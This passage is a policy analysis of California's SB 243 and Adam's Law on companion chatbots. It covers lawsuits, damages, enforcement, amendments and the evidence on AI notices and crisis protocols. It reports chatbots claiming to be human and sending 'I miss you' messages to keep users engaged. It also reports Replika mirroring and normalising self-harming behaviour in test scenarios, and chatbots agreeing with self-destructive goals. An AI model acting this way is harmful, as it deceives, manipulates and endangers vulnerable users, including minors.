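No suit against SB 243 or Adam's Law was known as of early December 2026. Technology companies have instead challenged California's social media laws. *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and Google sued in November over a ban on addictive features for children that takes effect in January. Adam's Law relies on that law, SB 976, for its fallback age check. If a court blocks SB 976's age rules, operators could argue that the fallback is blocked too.

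Challengers have had success in the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. NetChoice reports that five of the six provisions it challenged in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law on children's online services, remain blocked after the court's March 2026 decision.

At the 2025 hearing, Padilla also raised the risk that federal law would override the bill. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and called for federal legislation that would override them but spare child-safety laws. That exception fits Adam's Law better than SB 243, whose AI notice and crisis protocol also cover adults. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so an override would have to come from Congress or a valid federal regulation.

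Operators might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content that others provide, but they would have trouble showing that text from their own model came from someone else. Adam's Law says that it never requires an operator to violate federal law. That clause would settle a direct conflict, but it would not keep the chapter in force if Congress displaced state chatbot laws altogether.

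### What an injured user has to prove

Section 22605 allows a person who "suffers injury in fact as a result of a violation" to sue. "Injury in fact" comes from federal law on who may bring a case. The July 2025 analysis explains that it requires a concrete harm to the person suing that has already happened or is imminent. A user could not sue merely because a notice failed to appear. As an example of a harm that would qualify, staff described a user who has a mental health episode after a chatbot fails to provide a crisis referral.

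The plaintiff must also show that the violation caused the injury. In staff's example, the plaintiff would have to show that the referral would probably have made a difference. Causation would be even harder to prove for a missing AI notice if the user already knew the chatbot was software.

Staff assumed that anyone with a valid claim would have lost more than $1,000, so the statutory minimum would rarely matter. That may be wrong, because courts usually treat even a small loss of money as an injury in fact. Someone who paid $20 for a subscription after mistaking the chatbot for a human might therefore have a valid claim, and the $1,000 minimum would be 50 times the loss.

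Minimum damages are $1,000 "per violation", but SB 243 does not say how to count violations. Suppose a software fault switches off the three-hour reminders for 1,000 users the operator knows are minors. While the fault lasts, each user has ten seven-hour sessions, each of which should have included two reminders.

| What counts as one violation | Violations per user | Minimum for one injured user | Minimum if 50 users prove injury | Minimum if all 1,000 do |
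| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each user affected | 1 | $1,000 | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Each session | 10 | $10,000 | $500,000 | $10 million |
| Each missed reminder | 20 | $20,000 | $1 million | $20 million |

The same fault could cost 20 times as much under one counting method as under another. The amounts in the last column are unlikely, though, because the law requires injury and few of the 1,000 users could show that a missing reminder hurt them. The counting method also matters less when the harm is serious. A user with $15,000 in therapy bills would recover $15,000 if the court counted by user or by session, and $20,000 if it counted missed reminders.

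Operators can argue that claims over reminders missed in 2026 end on 1 January 2027 unless a court has already entered final judgment. California courts have long held that repealing a purely statutory right without a saving clause can end pending cases that depend on that right, and Adam's Law contains no saving clause for the known-minor duties.

The July 2026 analysis lists deaths and attacks that lawsuits or investigators have linked to chatbots, but mentions no claim under section 22605. That is unsurprising, because every American case on its list predates January 2026, when the right to sue began. Someone could still have filed a complaint elsewhere or since.

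### The Attorney General or the families?

CCIA objected in July 2025 that the bill would allow private lawsuits over "minor or technical violations", such as a brief delay in a notice. It preferred enforcement by the Attorney General, who could apply the law consistently and give companies guidance. TechNet's coalition added that private suits are prone to abuse and encourage secret settlements that other companies can't learn from.

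The objection about technical violations was weak even then, because the July draft already required injury in fact. But people can still file poor claims, and a company may pay to settle one when it cannot tell whether it faces $1,000 or $20,000 per user. The concern about secrecy is fair, because *Garcia* settled before a court could issue a final ruling on chatbot speech.

Padilla told the July hearing that there needed "to be a remedy here that is specific to this harm", but conceded that the state's courts were "on the verge of collapse". Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, made a broader case to a US Senate subcommittee, asking Congress to protect state product liability and consumer protection law so that families can hold companies and their investors accountable. She also asked Congress to stop companies from using trade secrecy to withhold children's data from their parents.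 A lawsuit can help parents get this data because a court can order a company to hand over its records.

Garcia's suit shows that families can sue without SB 243. Section 22605 adds specific duties they can sue over, a minimum award and attorney's fees, which matter most to people whose losses are too small to attract a lawyer.

Public prosecutors can probably enforce SB 243 already. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General and local prosecutors sue over business practices that violate other statutes, and SB 243 does not displace it. The dispute is over whether only the Attorney General should be able to sue. That would leave an injured family dependent on an office with limited staff and many other priorities.

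Adam's Law keeps both routes but makes the private one narrower.

| | SB 243, section 22605 | Adam's Law, private claim | Adam's Law, public action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured, adult or child | A harmed child, or a parent on the child's behalf | The Attorney General and certain local prosecutors |
| Duties covered | All of SB 243's duties | The crisis protocol, safeguards, default settings, AI notice and limits on output | All duties in the new chapter |
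| Harm required | Injury in fact | Actual harm: over $1,000 if financial, serious distress if emotional | None stated |
| Money | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional |

The limits on private claims would keep out the $20 subscriber, but they also exclude some more serious complaints. If an operator fails to check a child's age or sells the child's data, only a prosecutor, not the family, can sue under the new chapter. The July 2026 version would have let harmed children seek punitive damages, which the enacted list of remedies does not mention. The act also bars private plaintiffs from basing an Unfair Competition Law claim on a violation.

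The public penalties are a greater threat to companies. If the fault in the earlier example were a negligent violation of the new rules, the maximum penalty for 1,000 affected children would be $5 million, even if none could prove harm. Counting by affected child solves part of the problem in SB 243, but the act still does not specify whether ten faulty sessions with the same child are one violation or ten.

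Plaintiffs can still sue under Section 22605 as well as bring the new claim. A child who receives no crisis referral in August 2027 could sue under both laws, and an adult could still sue under SB 243. The $1,000 minimum will therefore continue to apply to the crisis protocol, the duty most closely tied to the deaths that led to SB 243.

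## Do notices and crisis protocols address the harms, and what have companies done?

The Tech Oversight Project withdrew its support for SB 243 on 7 September 2025, three days before the Assembly passed the bill. Its executive director, Sacha Haworth, wrote in *Re* (2025), a letter to Padilla, that late amendments had left the bill "little more than value signaling". The Legislature did cut the bill's most demanding provisions. Whether the remaining provisions protect anyone depends on how users respond to notices and how chatbots respond to users in crisis.

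### What the Legislature cut in 2025

The table compares the enacted law with the draft of 3 July 2025, as the California Legislature's committee analysis described it.

| Subject | Draft of 3 July 2025 | Enacted law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | Reasonable steps to stop chatbots giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use | No rule |
| AI notice | Every user, at the start and every three hours | Users who would otherwise be misled; three-hour reminders for known minors only |
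| Figures on suicide | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the operator referred users to a crisis service |
| Audits | Regular independent audits, with a public summary | None |

The amendments removed the engagement rule, which covered unpredictable rewards like those that keep people playing slot machines. It was the only part of the draft aimed at how these products hold users' attention. Not all the amendments favoured industry, since others added the duties toward known minors and extended the crisis protocol to harmful replies.

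In the letter, Haworth objected that the amendments of 4 September exempted games and smart speakers, removed independent audits, delayed the first reports until July 2027, and weakened protections, including by setting "the lowest possible bar" for keeping sexual content from minors.

The objection about audits has held up well. TechNet later wrote that the Legislature had removed the audits "following industry engagement", in a letter reprinted in the California Legislature's July 2026 analysis. As a result, SB 243 does not require anyone outside the company to check that a crisis protocol works as the operator describes.

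It is less clear who else withdrew. The Assembly floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), reported that the bill had lost some support because of the amendments, but it named only Tech Oversight. Another supporter, Transparency Coalition.AI, was missing from the Legislature's final list of supporters on 10 September. Its absence does not show that it withdrew, and it later supported both of Padilla's 2026 bills.

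Padilla responded to criticism that SB 243 was weak by calling it "a critical first step" in January 2026, when he was arguing for SB 300, according to the California Legislature's analysis of that bill. Adam's Law partly supports that view, since it brings back independent audits for larger operators. But in July 2026 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the new bill, was still asking for a ban on unpredictable rewards.

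### Do AI notices and break reminders help?

Some users believe a chatbot is human, and an AI notice can correct that belief. The floor analysis describes a Belgian father who came to believe a chatbot called Eliza was a real person before he died by suicide. State attorneys general wrote in December 2025 that chatbots had told children that the chatbots were human and felt abandoned. A clear notice might help in such cases, although it has to compete with what the chatbot tells the user. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, reported in 2025 that companion products convey a misleading "humanness" despite their built-in reminders.

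Many users who are attached to a chatbot, however, already know it is software. Fraser and colleagues, in a 2026 paper that California's legislative staff quoted, wrote that "cognitive awareness of artificiality does not preclude social or affective engagement". *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who wrote "I know this is an AI" and then described worrying about what would happen to the chatbot if the two of them could no longer talk. One post cannot show how common this is, and the paper offers hypotheses about harm without testing them. Still, the example fits the staff's 2025 argument that SB 243 was about emotional attachment more than deception. If attachment is the main harm, reminding users that the chatbot is software is unlikely to reduce it much.

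Many users will also never see the three-hour break reminder. The floor analysis cites an estimate that Character.AI's average user spends about two hours a day on the service. Someone who does that may be heavily attached without ever reaching three hours in one session. Harmful effects may also begin much sooner. Cheng and colleagues, writing in *Science* in March 2026, found that a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict and more convinced that they were right.

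Reminders could also upset some users. Knox and colleagues cite reports of Replika users who felt guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion, and of companions that said this hurt them. A prompt to take a break could add to that guilt, and a reminder that the companion isn't human could distress someone who has few other people to talk to. These risks are plausible but haven't been measured for California's reminder. The California State Association of Psychiatrists supported SB 243 and welcomed its notices.

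The notice is easy to provide and worth having as a rule against deception. It looks weak as a remedy for dependence, especially since SB 243 allows chatbot messages that urge the user to stay. The floor analysis describes companions that send inactive users messages such as "I miss you". The July draft's rule against encouraging more use could have covered those messages.

### How chatbots respond to users at risk

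SB 243's crisis protocol has a stronger rationale than its notices because it applies at the moment of danger. General-purpose chatbots seem to handle explicit statements of suicidal thoughts best. A study in *Psychiatric Services* found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude generally avoided answering the most dangerous questions about suicide but were inconsistent on less extreme questions that could still lead to harm (Associated Press report in Fortune, 2025).

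Later tests found a similar split. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), based on research with a Stanford Medicine laboratory, credited ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with improvements on explicit suicide and self-harm content. But according to Common Sense Media's announcement of the research, all four consistently failed to recognise other conditions that affect young people, such as anxiety, depression and eating disorders. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported in May that chatbots tend to agree with users, which becomes dangerous when a user's goal is self-destructive. By August, Axios' *Study* (2026) was reporting that chatbots had become better at identifying suicide risk.

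Companion apps may do worse, because their makers design them to be agreeable over many conversations. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested Replika with nine simulated users. They represented people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and members of the "incel" community, men who blame women for their lack of partners. A clinical psychologist selected the character descriptions, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the users' messages. Each user first chatted with Replika about everyday matters to build some history, then went through high-risk scenarios of up to 15 turns each.

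The researchers collected 1,674 exchanges across 25 scenarios and used a language model to judge each reply in context. It classified 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful, or about 250. The rates were much higher in some scenarios:

| Scenario | Share of replies judged harmful |
| --- | --- |
| Eating disorder, with behaviour to compensate for eating | 62.5% |
| Post-traumatic stress, with substance use | 56.2% |
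| Incel user, with violent thoughts | 31.2% |
| All scenarios | 15.2% |

Replika often mirrored or normalised what the user said. Its replies mostly expressed curiosity or caring and almost never disapproval. In a supplementary analysis, Character.AI also tended to go along with users' emotions.

The 15.2% figure does not estimate how often Replika harms its users, because the researchers chose scenarios likely to cause trouble and used software to simulate users. The worst scenarios are more informative than the rate. None of the three was mainly about suicide, so SB 243's protocol might never apply. An operator could refer every suicidal user to a hotline and still run a chatbot that encourages someone to skip meals, unless a court treats skipping meals as self-harm.

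Long conversations are hard for general assistants too. OpenAI calls recognising risk that becomes clear only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge", because the signs may be subtle and spread across many messages. ChatGPT now uses what the company calls safety summaries to help with this. Even a small failure rate matters because so many people are involved. According to OpenAI figures from October 2025, reported in ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, ChatGPT failed to direct people to resources such as helplines 9% of the time.

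The act also leaves open how explicit a user must be about suicidal thoughts before the operator must make a referral. Three weeks after SB 243 took effect, Common Sense Media (2026) reported that xAI's chatbot, Grok, directed users to help only after the most explicit mentions of self-harm. If xAI could argue that subtler remarks do not "express" suicidal ideation, Grok's behaviour might comply with the referral duty while missing many of the people the duty was meant to help.

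### Is a hotline referral enough?

Even a well-timed referral may not lead to help. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) explain that some people in crisis avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will or having the police sent to them. They also raise the possibility of treating chatbots as "gatekeepers", a role in which trained members of the public ask about suicidal thoughts, persuade the person to accept help and then refer them. Of these steps, SB 243 requires only the referral.

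AB 1988, a 2026 California bill sponsored by Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, proposed a stronger response. According to the California Legislature's April analysis, a chatbot would have to warn a user after a first credible statement of intent to harm themselves or others. If the user made a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange.

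A pause could interrupt a conversation that is making things worse, and human review would add judgment that software lacks. But Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting someone off in a crisis may amount to abandoning them. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults using a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. A pause might have deprived those users of something that was helping, at least until a moderator arrived. SB 243's loose wording has the advantage of letting operators change their response as the evidence improves.

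### The privacy cost of detection

Before operators can refer users to crisis services, they have to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts, usually by scanning private conversations with software. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that operators may have to keep chat logs and draw sensitive conclusions about users' mental health. That could go against users' wishes and conflict with operators' duties under privacy laws.

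The conflict between detecting risk and protecting privacy is partly avoidable. An operator can scan each message as it arrives, show the hotline number and count the referral without keeping the message. But a system that looks for danger building up over days has to keep some information about earlier conversations, so better detection tends to require more intrusion. Telling another person increases the privacy risk, which OpenAI has tried to limit in its Trusted Contact feature. When human reviewers see a serious concern, ChatGPT sends a short alert to a person the user has chosen, giving the general reason but no transcript.

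Operators must also choose their own "evidence-based methods", and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the act does not define "suicidal ideation" either. Clinicians have validated tools, such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which Saltz and Leibowicz describe as a common language for the severity of risk. But a clinician can ask follow-up questions and may know the patient's history of suicide attempts and self-harm, the strongest predictors of future risk. Most chatbots have no access to that history.

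Even clinicians predict suicide poorly. The primer quotes Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. A protocol built to predict deaths would raise many false alarms. False alarms are tolerable if they put a hotline number on the screen, but much less so if they lead to a call to the police. State guidance on acceptable methods would help operators choose, and it could set different standards of certainty for different responses.

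### What the yearly count can show

The California Department of Public Health says in *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025) that the annual reports will help it understand "the scope and nuances of suicide-related issues" on companion platforms. The department also plans to use them for policy recommendations. The psychiatrists' association expected figures on suicidal thoughts among minors, but the enacted law does not require operators to break their referrals down by age.

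Referral counts can mislead because better detection raises them. Suppose two operators each have 20,000 conversations in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts. One refers the user in 95% of them and reports 19,000 referrals, while the other refers the user in half and reports 10,000. The safer operator would appear to have a problem nearly twice as large. The July draft would have counted how often the chatbot brought up suicide, which is a more useful figure, though operators would have had good reason not to search thoroughly for those cases.

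The reports will still have some uses. A large operator that reports almost no referrals will have to explain why, and researchers will be able to compare companies' protocols. A sudden change in one company's count would also be worth investigating if its detection system had not changed. The department told legislators that its existing staff could collect and publish the data, which suggests that it does not plan to investigate much itself.

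### What companies have done

Operators have had to publish a crisis protocol since January 2026, but compliance is hard to check from outside. No public register lists the protocols, and the act does not require a page with SB 243 in its title, so an operator might comply through a help article or a safety announcement.

Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), which covers its conversational assistant Pi, cites the California statute and was clearly written to comply with it. Pi acknowledges a user's distress, encourages them to seek support and links to local crisis services. It also interrupts conversations that could encourage self-harm, and the company tests its models against its own safety benchmarks. But the page gives no benchmark scores and does not explain how Pi detects risk, so readers cannot tell how well these measures work.

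MatchWell, a small service for adults that calls its chatbots Digital Twins, says in its *Safety Protocols* that its system blocks the reply and shows crisis resources when it detects signs of self-harm. Pi instead tries to respond to the person first, although it may also pause the conversation. SB 243 appears to allow both approaches, even though one might be much better for users.

Most of the larger companies' known measures have weaker links to the law:

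| Company | Measure | Date | Connection with SB 243 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection AI | Published crisis protocol for Pi | Updated 22 December 2025 | Cites the statute |
| MatchWell | Published crisis protocol | Undated | Names SB 243 and plans for the 2027 report |
| xAI | Kids Mode for Grok, with content filters and a PIN | August 2025 | Came before the signing |
| OpenAI | Parental controls and alerts about teenagers in acute distress | Announced September 2025 | Followed the Raine lawsuit |
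| Meta | Blocked its chatbots from discussing suicide and self-harm with teenagers | September 2025 | Came before the signing |
| Character.AI | Ended under-18s' access to its companions | Announced October 2025, in effect 25 November | Followed several lawsuits |
| Google | Redesigned Gemini's crisis help | April 2026 | Followed a wrongful death lawsuit |
| Anthropic | Claude lists mental health resources when users mention suicide or self-harm | In place by April 2026 | None stated |

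OpenAI announced its controls a week after Adam Raine's parents sued, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI And Meta Say They’re Fixing AI Chatbots* (2025) reported. It also said it would redirect the most distressing conversations to more capable models, whatever the user's age. The family's lawyer dismissed the plans as "vague promises to do better". In late October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress better, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025).

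The cause of Character.AI's ban on minors is harder to identify. The company announced the ban 16 days after Newsom signed SB 243, and shutting out minors reduces a company's exposure to the law's duties toward users it knows are minors. But SB 243 did not require a ban, and legislative staff listed it among the steps companies took in response to lawsuits and growing concern. The lawsuits were probably the main cause and the new law an added reason, since lawsuits over deaths threaten far larger losses than SB 243's $1,000 minimum. The state health department published mental health resources the day before the cutoff because some teenagers might be upset to lose their companions.

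Google's changes came after the law took effect, but KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* connects them with litigation. The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, had sued over his son's death. CTV News reported that he asked the court, among other things, to require Gemini to refer suicidal users to crisis services. SB 243 already requires this of companion chatbots in California. Google also said it had trained Gemini not to act as a human-like companion or simulate intimacy. Besides any safety benefit, this training could help Google argue that Gemini falls outside SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot.

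Tech Brew (2026) mentions Claude's list of resources without linking it to any law. xAI's *Terms of Service* require users aged 13 to 17 to have a parent's permission, and warn that some features may produce sexual or violent dialogue. Crisis referrals are now common, and Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* confirms that most prominent AI companies use them or other crisis responses. None of these measures shows by itself whether a company meets all of SB 243's duties.

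TechNet argued in 2026 that there was "no empirical record" by which to judge whether SB 243 was working. TechNet is right that nobody can yet separate the law's effects from those of lawsuits, bad publicity and better models. But evidence is scarce partly because amendments that industry sought removed independent audits, which would have supplied some. Outside tests have also shown where chatbots still fail, which is a reason to improve the rules without waiting for official figures. Those figures will cover only referrals and protocols, so they will not show whether the break reminders helped anyone.
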